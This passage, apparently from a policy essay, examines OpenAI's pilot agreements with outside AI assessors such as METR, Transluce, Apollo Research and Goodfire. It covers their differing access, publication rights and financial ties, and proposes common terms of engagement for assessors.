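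OpenAI's other defence is that this is a first phase. In a statement to NPR, which Boise State Public Radio carried, it said that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That is plausible. METR and Redwood received extra days after the Hugging Face incident, so access can grow once work has begun. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to follow the six-week pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover more models and include information on how test results affect release decisions, but in November they had not settled the details.

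A pilot is more convincing if the company says beforehand what would lead it to expand access. For example, OpenAI could commit to opening a second training run if METR completes the first assessment without a security breach. Without such a condition, the company could make every later round another pilot. Charnock and colleagues accepted periodic reviews only as an interim step towards continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI also presented the November agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord. According to thezvi, it did so without mentioning Altman's pledge. The accord is much easier to keep than that pledge because it is so vague that almost any outside assessment would satisfy it.

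### Different terms for different assessors

Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each assessor, with very different amounts of time and access. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright and disclosed this, but the objection still deserves an answer. A public buyer must treat bidders equally, but OpenAI is a private company and the four organisations are not bidding for one contract, so it has no such duty.

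The assessors' tasks justify many of the differences in their terms. Goodfire needs access to the inside of a model to study it, while Transluce mainly needs OpenAI's tests and their results. Apollo Research is examining training, evaluations and internal use, which should take longer than reviewing one set of tests. Giving all four assessors the same access would either expose secrets to some that don't need them or withhold access that others need.

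Differences in what assessors may tell the public are harder to explain by their tasks. Apollo Research plans to report on models in internal use, whereas Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models. This restriction harms Transluce's work less than it would harm Apollo Research's, because Transluce can use released models to illustrate weaknesses in a test. But information about internal models is equally sensitive whoever publishes it, and OpenAI could have relied on redaction in both cases. Anthropic's separate rule for new evaluators has even less to do with the task, because it depends on who the evaluator is.

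Uneven publication rights also create a bargaining problem, because a developer has reason to choose an assessor who does not insist on disclosing refusals over one who does. Brundage and colleagues wanted standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also called for disclosure of financial ties and for cooling-off periods when people move between auditors and AI companies. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, so the company seems to have accepted some of these proposals.

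The four differ considerably in their financial ties. Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks this closely resembles contract work. The newsletter also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a Goodfire finding is still closer to a supplier's report than to an audit. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which makes it less dependent on fees, but donations cannot secure access to a developer's models.

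A developer could deal with most of these problems by separating the terms that depend on the task from those that do not. Scope, systems and duration would go in an annex for each assessor. The common terms would give every assessor the same right to say what access it had asked for, what the company refused, whether redactions affected its conclusions, and who paid for the work. Developers could adopt these terms without revealing more about their models, since Transluce's agreement already contains most of them.
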